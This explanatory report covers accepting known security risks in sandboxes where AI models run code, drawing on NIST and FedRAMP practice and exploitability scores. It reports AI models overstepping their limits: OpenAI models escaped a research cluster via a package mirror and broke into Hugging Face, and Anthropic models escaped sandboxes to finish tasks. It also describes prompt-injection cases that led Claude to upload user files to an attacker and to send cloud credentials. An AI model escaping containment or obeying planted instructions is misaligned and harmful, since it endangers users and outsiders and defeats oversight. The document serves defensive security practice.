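# Time-limited risk acceptance for security risks in AI code execution environments

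## How AI systems run code, and why known risks stay open

A time-limited risk acceptance is a recorded decision to keep operating with a known security risk until a stated date. Organisations often face this decision when they let AI models write and run programs, usually within seconds and with nobody reading the code first. These programs run in a code execution environment, which consists of machines, isolation layers, network paths and supporting services. Its sandbox is meant to confine running code to permitted files, processes and network destinations. The operator may learn of a serious flaw that it cannot fix at once, or may have switched off a protection because a job would not run with it on. Whether it can reasonably keep operating depends on what the code could reach if the confinement failed.

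### From prompt to output

Suppose a manager asks an analytics product for the top five countries by sales. The application passes the question to a language model, the model writes a short Python program, and the application runs it on the company's data. The result goes back to the manager or to the model, which may then write another program. An agent is a model that keeps using tools until it reaches a goal, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this loop of writing code, running it and returning the result as the basis of a surprising share of working agents. Results returned to the model are added to the text it works from. Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that data returned by any tool can therefore influence what the agent does next.

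NVIDIA's red team, staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, reviewed an analytics workflow of this kind. The workflow's central software library filtered dangerous operations out of the generated code, but the team bypassed the filter and ran its own commands on the machine, according to NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*. NVIDIA concluded that code written in response to untrusted input is itself untrusted, regardless of who owns the model. Because a filter has to anticipate every harmful program, security depends mostly on the sandbox, which limits what any program can access. A weakness in the sandbox therefore matters more than it would in software that runs only its maker's code.

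### Four settings

A chat assistant's code tool runs on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes running such code in a container on isolated infrastructure, with a file system that lasts for one session. The code cannot reach the user's own computer, but Anthropic still has to protect its infrastructure and protect customers from one another.

A coding agent on a laptop, by contrast, runs command-line tools with the same permissions as its user, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains, so it can reach source code and stored keys. Anthropic at first relied on asking the developer before each risky step. Users approved roughly 93% of the requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. The company then added a sandbox enforced by the operating system, which cut requests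 by 84%. Many developers have no sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 (38.2%) ran one. He recruited through his own network and his university and treats the result as anecdotal. A third of his respondents worked in security, so the share among ordinary developers may well be lower.

Hosted sandbox companies sell code execution as a service. A customer's agent sends code over the internet to a provider such as E2B, which runs it in a small virtual machine that starts in under 200 milliseconds and returns the output. Modal offers a similar service with better support for GPUs, the processors on which AI workloads run. Programs from different customers share the same hardware. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, built its Firecracker virtual machines, which E2B uses, on the principle that customer workloads are both "sacred" and "malicious",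 and it runs thousands of them on one machine. A program that escapes its sandbox endangers other customers, who had no part in any decision to accept the risk.

AI laboratories also run model-written code at scale while they train and test models. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident describes a research cluster that gave each run its own container with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. Restrictions varied because some workloads were meant to have no internet access, while others needed limited browsing or packages. For cybersecurity tests, OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. As a result, capable unreleased models ran inside the company's research infrastructure with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Some of these models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

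### The isolation layers

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs use system calls to request these resources. The isolation layers differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls.

Operating-system process limits are the lightest form of isolation. Linux can restrict which system calls a program makes and which files it opens, and macOS has an equivalent. These limits add little overhead, but the confined program still calls the same kernel that enforces them. *Introduction to gVisor security* describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise", where the host is the underlying machine. Tight limits are also hard to write for software that needs very broad system calls. GPU work, for example, relies on the general-purpose call that programs use to communicate with device drivers.

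A container packages a program with its own libraries and gives it a private view of files, processes and the network. Linux builds this view from the same kernel features, and every container on a machine shares the host's kernel. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (Sroor, Das and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 129 studies and described risks across the whole life of a container, from its starting image to the host and the network. The shared kernel is the most obvious weakness, since one kernel flaw can be enough for an escape. One example is Copy Fail, a flaw that emerged in spring 2026. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) warned that it affected all major Linux distributions with kernels released since 2017. A local user without privileges could use it to gain root, the account with full control of a machine, and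 the University of Toronto's notice on Copy Fail also classed it as a container escape.

A user-space kernel sits between the sandboxed program and the host kernel. gVisor, the open-source program that Anthropic uses for its chat tool, intercepts the sandboxed program's system calls and handles them in its own code. When the program requests its process number, for example, gVisor looks it up in its own table without involving the host kernel. gVisor still makes a restricted set of calls to the host kernel, so some sharing remains. Its developers say that an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host kernel, which have no code in common. The drawbacks are that kernel features gVisor has not rebuilt are unavailable inside it, and programs that make many system calls run more slowly.

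A micro virtual machine, or microVM, gives each workload its own complete but stripped-down Linux kernel. Having root access inside the microVM does not give a program root access on the host. Workloads still share the physical processor, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the code that imitates hardware devices. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that this device code can be more complicated than a simple system call, and that its bugs can be just as serious. gVisor's developers have a reason to stress this because gVisor competes with virtual machines, but Prasakis, whose own sandbox is a microVM, also says that security depends on the implementation as well as the architecture. Neither microVMs nor gVisor stops hardware side channels, in which one program learns another's secrets from the behaviour of a shared processor.

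Stronger isolation can make an AI system harder to monitor. When Anthropic put its desktop agent Cowork into a virtual machine, corporate security teams found that their software could no longer monitor activity inside it. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Network paths, credentials and the orchestrator

None of these layers determines where the sandbox's traffic may go. Egress is traffic that leaves the sandbox, either directly or through a service the sandbox can reach. Podala Narasimha recommends blocking egress by default and then allowing named destinations, but giving most sandboxes that run generated code no outside access.

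Data can still leak when a program may contact only a list of permitted destinations. Cowork's list had to include Anthropic's API because the product cannot work without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and that Claude would then upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The egress proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now treats permitting a domain as granting access to every function available there. A reviewer who approves a destination should therefore consider what a program can do there, including through someone else's account.

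Package mirrors raise the same difficulty. Most useful programs need libraries written by others, and a mirror is an internal server that supplies copies so the sandbox does not have to contact public sites. A web cache does something similar for web pages. Both limit the sandbox's internet access without removing it, because the sandbox can connect to the server, which usually has its own connection to the internet. In OpenAI's cluster, the package mirror became the agents' main way out. An attacker who finds a flaw in such a service does not need to break the container, so a stronger container would not have helped there.

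How far a breach spreads depends on credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens). It is safest to keep them out of the sandbox. Prasakis does this with a small program on the host that adds the agent's credential to its requests after they leave the sandbox. OpenAI, by contrast, had given many unrelated research workloads the same credential for the package mirror.

The orchestrator, usually Kubernetes, is the software that starts, places and removes containers across many machines. It can give a container an identity token for sending commands to the cluster. Code that holds a powerful token can reach other machines without exploiting the kernel. Podala Narasimha would disable these tokens for every sandbox that runs generated code, and would also forbid containers that mount the host's directories or run with special privileges.

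### Who the adversary may be

The simplest adversary on a hosted service is a malicious user who signs up and submits hostile code. If the service accepts code directly, the user does not have to deceive the model.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or a log entry, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This can happen even when the customer is not hostile. Training reduces the danger. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the success rate rose to 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. The higher rate matters more when an attacker can keep trying. The instructions can also arrive through an innocent user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste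 in a routine-looking prompt that asked Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

A breach may also involve no attacker, because a model can pursue its assigned task by means that nobody authorised. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a job. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account of the July break-in, said OpenAI's agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI called the models' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluations.

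The motive hardly matters for containment. Prasakis treats the agent as hostile whatever the cause, and Podala Narasimha assumes that a successful injection gives the attacker full control of the agent's choices. A risk acceptance should start from the same assumptions, because an operator who argues that its customers are trustworthy has addressed malicious users but not the other two possibilities.

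### Why fixes wait

Security teams commonly rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3, a score from 7.0 to 8.9 is high and one from 9.0 to 10.0 is critical, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and CERT/CC's *CVSS Qualitative Severity Rating Scale*. Copy Fail scored 7.8, which is high. The score describes the flaw in general, so operators may need to rescore it for their own environments. Copy Fail requires the attacker to have local access already, which is an obstacle on many servers, but a code execution environment gives that access to anyone whose code it runs.

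The most obvious reason for delay is that no patch exists. A researcher reported Dirty Frag, another Linux flaw that gives root access, to the kernel's maintainers on 30 April 2026. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) dates its public disclosure to 7 May, and The Hacker News (2026) described it as still unpatched when the details emerged. The first patch may also not be enough. On 13 May the University of Cologne added a warning about a variant called Fragnesia, which needed further kernel fixes, and UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists more flaws of the same class from that month. An operator that had patched promptly would have had to patch again within days.

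Even when a patch exists, the hardware may delay its installation. A GPU driver includes a part that runs inside the kernel and has to match it, so a corrected kernel can leave a machine unable to use its GPUs until the vendor releases a new driver. A kernel update also normally requires a restart, and the operator must first drain the machine by sending it no new sessions and either waiting for the running ones to finish or moving them elsewhere. Draining is quick when sessions last a minute. It is expensive on a fully booked cluster in the middle of a long training run, though operators seldom publish the cost.

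Concerns about speed and convenience delay security improvements that need no patch. A virtual machine must boot a kernel and reserve memory, and any failure during startup can stop the product from working. After this happened with Cowork, Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine but kept code execution inside. Of the 35 developers in Prasakis's survey who had never used a sandbox, 60% had not considered one and about a quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort.

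Finally, some work cannot be done under full restrictions. An agent that installs current packages needs a way to reach them, and one that configures an operating system may need root inside its sandbox. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. The need for looser isolation is ordinary, but whether a particular job justifies it is a separate judgement.

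### A known flaw and a loosened control

These delays lead organisations to accept two kinds of risk. The first is a known flaw in a component, as when an operator keeps running a kernel with the Copy Fail bug. The flaw has a public identifier and a score, scanners can find it, and someone else is usually responsible for fixing it.

The other is a control the organisation has loosened on purpose. Prasakis describes two examples from his own sandbox, which gives the agent write access to the developer's current folder, so the agent can alter or destroy anything there, and automatically opens the sandbox's network ports to the laptop. He records both as risks deliberately accepted for usability. Because the sandbox is working as designed, there is no CVSS score and no vendor patch to wait for. The control stays loose until somebody in the organisation tightens it, which makes it much easier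 to forget.

An environment can easily have both at once. A kernel flaw that gives root is worse on a machine whose sandboxes can also reach the open internet, because the attacker can send out any data that root access exposes. If one team accepts the kernel risk and another accepted the network risk months earlier, each may have judged its own risk correctly, but nobody will have assessed the two together.

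## What counts as accepting a risk, and who may do it

A risk is accepted when somebody with the authority to accept it knows about it and decides to take it. Leaving a flaw open without that decision is not risk acceptance, although the service keeps running in both cases. Standards bodies have defined the decision fairly closely and agree on most of it. They are less clear about how large a risk an organisation may accept, and about who may accept a risk that would fall on someone else.

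### The possible responses to a risk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance that federal agencies follow and many companies use. NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (2011) lists five responses to a risk: accept it, avoid it, mitigate it, share it or transfer it. An operator whose sandboxes run on a kernel with a known flaw avoids the risk if it shuts down the affected machines, and mitigates it if it moves untrusted code into microVMs. It could share the risk by contracting a hosted sandbox company to run the code, or transfer the liability to an insurer. If it carries on as before, it accepts the risk. NIST warns that transfer reduces neither the likelihood of harm nor its consequences. For example, an insurer may compensate the operator for a breach that still leaks customers' files.

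The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27005, the international standard on information security risk, lists much the same choices as NIST in slightly different words: avoiding, modifying, retaining and sharing a risk. Retaining corresponds to NIST's acceptance. ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for certifying a company's security management, requires the company to have risk owners approve its plan for treating risks and accept the risk that remains.

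Organisations usually combine these responses. FedVTE, a US government training programme, teaches that accepting a risk typically does not reduce it, but that an organisation may accept the risk that remains after other measures have reduced it. In a NIST example similar to a loosened sandbox, an organisation accepts the risk of an unfiltered outside connection for a limited time during an emergency. It then cuts the connection, searches for malware or unauthorised access from the unfiltered period, and finally installs controls that can handle such connections safely. The search matters because cutting the connection does not remove an intruder who has already come through it.

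NIST's glossary describes a risk response as an "intentional and informed decision" about an identified risk. A manager who approves a kernel exception without knowing that strangers run code on the machine has not made an informed decision.

The limit on how much risk an organisation may accept is less clear. NIST calls acceptance appropriate when the risk falls within the organisation's tolerance, as when data centres in the north-eastern United States accept the small risk of an earthquake. It also allows organisations to accept moderate or high risks for compelling operational needs, such as giving sensitive information to first responders trying to stop a terrorist attack. These two positions conflict unless the organisation's tolerance already allows for urgent cases. A high or critical flaw in a sandbox will rarely count as a small risk, so the operator normally has to rely on compelling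 need. Acceptance then depends heavily on the stated reason, and the inconvenience of a fix would not meet NIST's standard.

### What people confuse with acceptance

FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, makes more precise distinctions than NIST does. It defines a false positive as a detected vulnerability that is not present in an exploitable state. Vulnerable code that sits on a machine without running can qualify, but a flaw that the provider has since fixed cannot, because it was once present. A false positive leaves no risk to accept, so a provider needs good evidence to claim one. On a machine that runs model-written code, showing that a vulnerable kernel component is not loaded is not enough if a program in the sandbox could cause the kernel to load it.

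Lowering a severity rating is also a factual judgment. The security owner, who assesses the risk, concludes that the flaw is real but would do less harm here than its published score indicates, perhaps because the machine holds no customer data. Somebody must still decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Teams under pressure have an incentive to argue for a lower rating instead of seeking acceptance, since a flaw rated medium may not need a senior signature.

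A remediation plan records how the organisation will fix a flaw and by when. Federal agencies call it a plan of action and milestones. Control CA-5 in NIST's catalogue, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, requires one for planned repairs. Under control RA-7, as reproduced on myctrl.tools, the organisation first chooses how to respond to a risk. It writes a plan entry if it intends to mitigate the risk but cannot do so immediately, but it must give a justification if it accepts the risk.

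A time-limited acceptance needs both a plan to fix the flaw and a person with authority who takes responsibility for running the system with the flaw until the fix arrives. A deadline in a ticketing system shows that an engineer intends to install the patch in March, but it doesn't show that anyone with authority agreed to run the service unpatched until then.

A compensating control is a substitute measure that reduces the risk. If an operator cannot patch the kernel but blocks all egress from its sandboxes, an attacker who breaks out may gain less, although the kernel flaw remains. FedRAMP calls such a flaw partially mitigated while a risk of exploitation remains, and fully mitigated once either the likelihood or the impact is negligible. Under its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), even a fully mitigated flaw still exists until the provider eliminates it. A control that works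 therefore reduces the risk the signatory has to accept, but does not replace the acceptance.

Neglect can leave the same flaw open without anyone deciding to accept it, and FedRAMP's terms differ from NIST's on this point. FedRAMP's "accepted vulnerability" includes any flaw that the provider does not intend to fix or fully mitigate, as well as any that it has failed to deal with by the end of a maximum overdue period. *FedRAMP VDR & VER*, a guide from the compliance software company Anecdotes, gives that period as 192 days. A flaw that the provider forgot about could therefore be labelled "accepted" even though nobody decided to accept it. The label is still useful because, according to Anecdotes, the provider then has to disclose the flaw, but an auditor should not treat it as proof that anyone made a decision.

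### Formal categories of exception

Under FedRAMP's older process, a cloud provider that could not meet a requirement filed a deviation request. Ignyte, a compliance company, lists the types as false positive, risk adjustment and operational requirement. A risk adjustment lowers the severity rating, and an operational requirement covers a real flaw that the provider cannot fix without disrupting the service. The provider sent the agency a form, its plan-of-action entry and supporting evidence, and the agency approved or refused the request. All three types used the same form, but only an operational requirement is a risk acceptance in NIST's sense. Companies with a single "exception" process easily blur the same distinction.

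FedRAMP is now replacing the monthly scanning regime that process belonged to. On 10 June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to prioritise security updates by public exposure, known exploitation, ease of automated attack and technical impact. Within a week, FedRAMP responded by making its new vulnerability rules compulsory. Providers could adopt them from 4 July and must follow them from 7 December 2026. Most of the older certified services use monthly scanning, which FedRAMP's *Emergency Test* (2026), a notice to providers, describes as insufficient. A provider that has not switched can keep its certification under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. For a company modelling its own exceptions on FedRAMP's, the new definitions are a better starting point than the old request form.

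FedRAMP's new rules also count misconfigurations, exposures and other weaknesses in protection as vulnerabilities, along with software bugs, whether intentional or not. A deliberately loosened sandbox therefore needs the same tracking as a flawed kernel, even if no scanner ever reports it.

The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for contractors sorts exceptions by whether a fix is feasible. Its programme rule has been in force since December 2024. A "temporary deficiency" is one for which a known fix is available or in progress, and the contractor must track it in a plan of action. An "enduring exception" covers systems that cannot feasibly comply in full, such as some medical devices and test equipment. It needs no plan of action, only an entry in the system's security plan. A sandbox waiting for a patched kernel would be a temporary deficiency. The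 rule sets no standard duration for temporary deficiencies.

Azure Policy, Microsoft's tool for enforcing configuration rules in its cloud, offers a similar choice. Customers mark an exemption as "mitigated" if they meet the rule's purpose by another method, and as "waiver" if they temporarily accept that they do not comply. For the unpatched kernel with blocked egress, "waiver" would usually be the accurate label, because blocking egress does not do everything a patch would. The expiry date is optional, and a waiver without one is permanent in practice.

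### Who assesses and who signs

In US federal agencies, an authorising official decides whether to accept a risk. According to CSF Tools' *CA-6*, this must be a senior official, who authorises the system before it starts operating. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (December 2018) allows only the authorising official to accept risk. A representative may carry out the analysis, but the official cannot delegate the acceptance. The system's owner and the security officers provide evidence and advice.

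Most companies have no authorising official, but they can divide the work in the same way between a risk owner and a security owner. The risk owner answers for any harm and should be able to weigh a breach against an outage, pay for a fix and shut the service down. The security owner knows how an attacker might use the flaw and whether the mitigations are likely to hold, but usually cannot say what a month without the service would cost. If the security owner signed the acceptance, the people who profit from the service would also have less reason to pay for a fix.

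NIST advises organisations to hold leaders accountable only for what they can affect. By that test, a product manager who can neither stop a service nor fund its replacement is the wrong person to accept its risks, even if the organisation chart lists them as its owner.

Many organisations have not settled who decides whether to accept a risk. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) reviewed 57 studies that had collected data directly from practitioners, and found that uncertainty about who was responsible for decisions on vulnerabilities was among the most persistent problems. *Risk Management Practices in Information Security* (Brunner, Sauerwein and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 26 organisations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and found that they relied heavily on manual data collection and on potentially subjective decisions among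 several stakeholders. The survey is small and six years old, but the newer review has a similar finding. Neither study shows that having a named signatory prevents breaches.

Larger risks normally need approval from someone more senior. UpGuard's *RA-7*, a guide from a security software vendor, describes this tiering by severity as typical and recommends recording who may approve each type of response. For example, a company might let a department head accept a medium risk but require an executive to accept a high one and the chief executive to accept a critical one.

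Such a scheme needs to specify which rating determines who signs. If it uses the adjusted rating, a team can avoid needing the executive's signature by persuading the security owner to lower the rating. It is safer to use the published score unless someone outside the team has approved the adjustment. A loosened control has no published score, so the security owner has to rate it by the harm it could allow.

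Severity is also a poor guide when risks interact, such as when one team accepts a kernel flaw and another accepts open egress. NIST assigns a "risk executive", which can be one person or a committee, to consider risk across the whole organisation. Authorising officials consult it before they decide and report their decisions afterwards. A smaller company could get much of the benefit by keeping all its acceptances in one register and requiring the security owner to check it before each new acceptance.

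### The case for and against a security veto

Under NIST's framework, security officers advise and the authorising official decides, so security officers have no veto. There are good reasons to give them one. NIST observes that an organisation's tolerance for risk depends heavily on the personal attitudes of its senior leaders, and that tolerant organisations may pursue short-term efficiency in ways that make later failure more likely. A risk owner with a launch date sees the effects of delay every day, whereas a breach may never happen. In a code execution environment, a breach may also harm other customers or outsiders, and the security owner may be the only person in the decision with any reason to represent their interests.

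The main argument against a veto is that a security owner who blocks a service takes no blame for the lost business but could take a great deal for a breach, so refusing will often be the safer choice for them personally. The risk owner can also treat a decision not to veto as proof that the risk was acceptable. Teams that expect a refusal may stop reporting their exceptions. If security shuts down a hosted sandbox, some of its users will run the same code on their laptops, often without a sandbox.

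A right to escalate avoids most of these problems. If the security owner objects, the decision moves up a level, and the objection stays in the record in their own words. NIST's framework has a similar provision for privacy disputes. When an authorising official and the agency's senior privacy official cannot agree on how to protect personal information, government-wide guidance sets out how to resolve the dispute.

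Escalation works better when the organisation also sets a few limits in advance. FedRAMP, for instance, tells providers to fix any flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities by CISA's due date, even if they have fully mitigated it. Such a limit achieves much of what a veto would, without anyone having to block a colleague's launch at the last minute. The security owner should still be able to suspend a service during an active attack, when there is no time to consult anyone.

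### What the record should contain

NIST requires agencies to keep an accepted deficiency on record and to monitor it for changes. UpGuard suggests recording each finding's source, severity, response, rationale, responsible person and target date. That is probably enough for an ordinary office server. NIST's list for risk responses also includes interim measures, events that should prompt another review, and anything else the response depends on. These additions matter more for a sandbox, where the fix may depend on another company and the threat can change within days. The following fields draw on both lists.

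| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Finding | The flaw's identifier and published score or, for a loosened control, the normal requirement and the current setting |
| Scope | The machines, software versions, workloads and customers that the acceptance covers |
| Reason | Why the organisation cannot fix the flaw or restore the control now, and what it would cost to stop the service |
| Assessment | The security owner's judgement of exploitability and likely harm, the evidence for it, and any disagreement |
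| Controls | Each compensating control, who maintains it, and how the team knows that it works |
| Risk owner | The name, position and signature of the person who accepts the residual risk, with the date |
| Expiry date | The day on which the permission lapses |
| Review triggers | Events that reopen the decision early, such as a published exploit or a new type of workload |
| Exit plan | The permanent fix, who will deliver it, what it depends on, and what happens if it does not arrive |

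An acceptance with a vague scope, such as "the sandbox cluster", can end up covering every machine that the company later adds to the cluster. FedRAMP advises providers not to bring new machines into service with known exploited vulnerabilities, even though it gives them time to repair existing ones. An acceptance can likewise exclude new machines by listing the ones it covers by name.

The assessment needs evidence from the system itself. FedRAMP's definitions exclude generative AI output from the factual record of a system's state, even though having a language model draft the record could save time. If the assessment relies on blocked egress, the record should therefore include the result of an actual network test.

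Records also go out of date. FedRAMP's new rules replace the traditional security plan with a Security Decision Record, which the provider maintains throughout the life of the service. If the record's description of a control becomes inaccurate, FedRAMP counts the inaccuracy itself as a vulnerability. This rule is demanding but sensible for risk acceptances, because a signatory who relied on a firewall that someone has since reconfigured is no longer taking the risk described in the record.

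### Hard cases

An engineer who tells a vulnerability scanner to stop reporting a flaw that does not exist is dealing with a false positive and should keep the evidence. If the flaw is real and the risk owner has signed an acceptance, suppressing the alert only reduces noise, and the suppression should end on the same day as the acceptance. In any other case, the organisation is neglecting the flaw and has made it harder to notice. FedRAMP requires providers to treat failures in their detection process as vulnerabilities, and a scanner rule that hides a real flaw is arguably such a failure.

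An allowlist entry is harder to classify because somebody added it on purpose. Perhaps an engineer permitted a domain two years ago so that a job could download a dataset, and nobody has looked at it since. The engineer probably knew no more about everything a program could do at that address than Anthropic did when it permitted its own API. Without an assessment or a signature, the entry is a loosened control that nobody has accepted, and its age is no evidence that it is safe. The owner of the environment should either remove it or assess it and sign for it.

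A developer who switches off a coding agent's permission prompts has accepted the risk only if it is theirs to accept. On a personal computer with personal files, the developer may well be the risk owner. But a work laptop usually holds the employer's source code and keys, and most developers have no authority to accept the risk of losing them. The employer can accept that risk for everyone through a policy that permits the setting under stated conditions, such as the use of an operating-system sandbox. This may be better than keeping the prompts, because users approve them so readily. If the employer has no such policy, a developer who switches off the prompts takes a risk on its behalf without its knowledge.

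### Risks to people who never agreed

NIST counts harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation as part of the risk that an authorising official must consider, but the official does not need the agreement of those affected. That is easier to defend for a government agency, which answers to the public through elected leaders, than for a private company that runs other people's code. In one case NIST describes, an agency head might order every subordinate organisation to rely on the others' security assessments. Whoever issues such an order explicitly accepts the resulting risks for all of them and is accountable for the outcome. This works because the agency head has authority over those organisations, whereas a sandbox operator has no such authority over its customers, let alone strangers.

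Customers can at least be warned and decide for themselves. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) advises agencies to use providers' reports to maintain their own plans of action, for instance when they authorise continued use of a service whose accepted vulnerabilities put agency systems at risk. The agency therefore still makes its own decision about a risk the provider has accepted.

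Commercial operators could do something similar. They need not publish details that would help an attacker, and FedRAMP warns its providers against doing so. They would only need to tell customers that isolation between them is weaker than usual, what date this will end, and how to protect sensitive work until then. Customers' agreement means little unless the warning comes early enough for them to move that work elsewhere.

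Outsiders do not get even that choice: Hugging Face was not a customer of OpenAI's research cluster, and nobody asked it to accept the risk of the tests there. When consent is impossible, an operator cannot properly accept a serious risk on an outsider's behalf. It can either reduce the risk until little remains or not run the workload. An operator may reasonably accept a flaw that exposes only its own disposable test machines, but it needs a much stronger case for letting a capable model's code reach the open internet.

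NIST sets no threshold for such cases and holds that there is no correct level of risk tolerance, so each operator has to set its own limit. The security owner could describe in every record the worst plausible harm to someone outside the company. If that harm is serious, the most senior signatory should make the decision, even when the flaw's score would not require it.

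## How exploitability is judged

Whoever signs a risk acceptance relies on the security owner's judgement of exploitability, meaning how likely someone is to use the flaw against this particular environment and how easily they could do it. Public scores and lists help with part of this judgement. They help companies sort through tens of thousands of flaws, mostly on machines that an attacker must first get into, whereas a code execution environment already runs strangers' programs.

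### Severity scores

CVSS comes from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* divides CVSS metrics into three groups. Base metrics describe qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and across environments: where the attacker must be, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a user has to do something, and how much harm it does. Temporal metrics describe qualities that change, such as whether exploit code exists and whether the vendor has released a fix. Environmental metrics let an organisation override the base values to suit its own systems.

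Security notices usually give only the base score. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that NVD does not supply the other two scores by default because they depend on the organisation and the date. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), warns that the base score measures severity and cannot be the only measure of risk.

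Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* replaces the temporal metrics with threat metrics. Its default values for threat and environment assume the highest severity. As in the previous version, an operator can lower the score by showing that no exploit exists, but cannot raise it when attacks begin.

### Forecasts and records of attack

FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). *The EPSS Model* defines it as a daily estimate of the probability that somebody will observe exploitation activity within the next 30 days. The model learns from evidence of past attacks and from details such as a flaw's age, its vendor, published exploit code and mentions online. It does not account for an organisation's own controls or the harm an attack would do.

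EPSS version 5 was released in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security, which builds the model and ran the test itself, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that the model's ranking score rose from 0.514 to 0.633, on a scale where guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect model gets 1. A new version can also change a flaw's score without any new real-world activity. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* (2026) shows one flaw's score rising from 0.09% to 0.69% on 15 June, the day version 5 was due.

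CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) gives its entry requirements: a public identifier, clear evidence of active exploitation, and clear guidance on a remedy. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) points out that a vulnerability is either in the catalogue or not, with no ranking.

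A flaw's absence from CISA's KEV catalogue is weak evidence that nobody is using it. In *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026) counted 1,536 entries in KEV in March 2026, compared with 4,621 in a similar list from the security company VulnCheck and 6,810 in VulnDB, a commercial database. Jericho works on VulnDB and so has an interest in the comparison, but VulnCheck's free list is also three times as long as CISA's.

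### Decision trees and supplier statements

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a recommended action instead of a number. CISA's version has four decision points, which Koscinski and colleagues describe:

- whether attackers already use the flaw, or only a public demonstration exists, or neither
- whether an attacker gains partial or total control of the vulnerable component
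- whether an attacker could automate the early steps of the attack
- how much damage the organisation's mission and the public would suffer

The answers lead to one of four labels. "Track" and "Track*" mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, "Attend" means fixing it sooner and telling supervisors, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible with leadership involved. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* says that EPSS can inform the first answer. SSVC takes more work than looking up a score, but a security owner can also apply its last three questions to a loosened control. EPSS and KEV cover only flaws with public identifiers.

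A product's supplier issues a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement to declare, in machine-readable form, whether a given flaw affects the product. The status can be affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier that declares a product not affected normally gives a reason, for instance that the vulnerable code is missing or that the product never runs it. The second reason is much less reassuring in a sandbox, because a customer's program may call functions that the supplier's own program doesn't.

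### How well the instruments agree

Koscinski and colleagues compared four scoring systems on the same 600 flaws, which Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. They collected CVSS and EPSS scores, calculated a third set with an academic tool, the Exploitability Index, and had an experienced team assess the flaws by hand using SSVC. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems. Only five flaws appeared near the top of all four rankings.

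Some of this disagreement is expected, since severity and likelihood are different. The results for the 13 flaws in KEV are more informative. Twelve had a CVSS score of at least 7.0, but EPSS gave nine a less than 10% chance of exploitation and had no score for three. The SSVC label depended on the organisation's own answer about impact, with all 13 labelled "Act" if it assumed high impact and none if it assumed low impact.

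The researchers also checked EPSS against all 1,226 flaws then in KEV. Only 19.9% had reached a score of 50% before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score. The 50% threshold is a harsh test, because a sound 30-day forecast of a rare event will seldom reach it. The study used monthly scores from older versions of EPSS, so it does not show how version 5 performs.

Shimizu and Hashimoto examined 28,377 flaws published in the 13 months to April 2023 and found 90 that security vendors had publicly reported as exploited. They then tested several rules for choosing which flaws to fix urgently.

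| Rule | Share of selected flaws that attackers had exploited | Share of exploited flaws that the rule selected |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7.0 or more | 0.5% | 90.0% |
| In KEV | 74.3% | 86.7% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 4.9% | 48.9% |
| In KEV or EPSS of 0.088 or more, and CVSS of 7.0 or more | 9.1% | 85.6% |

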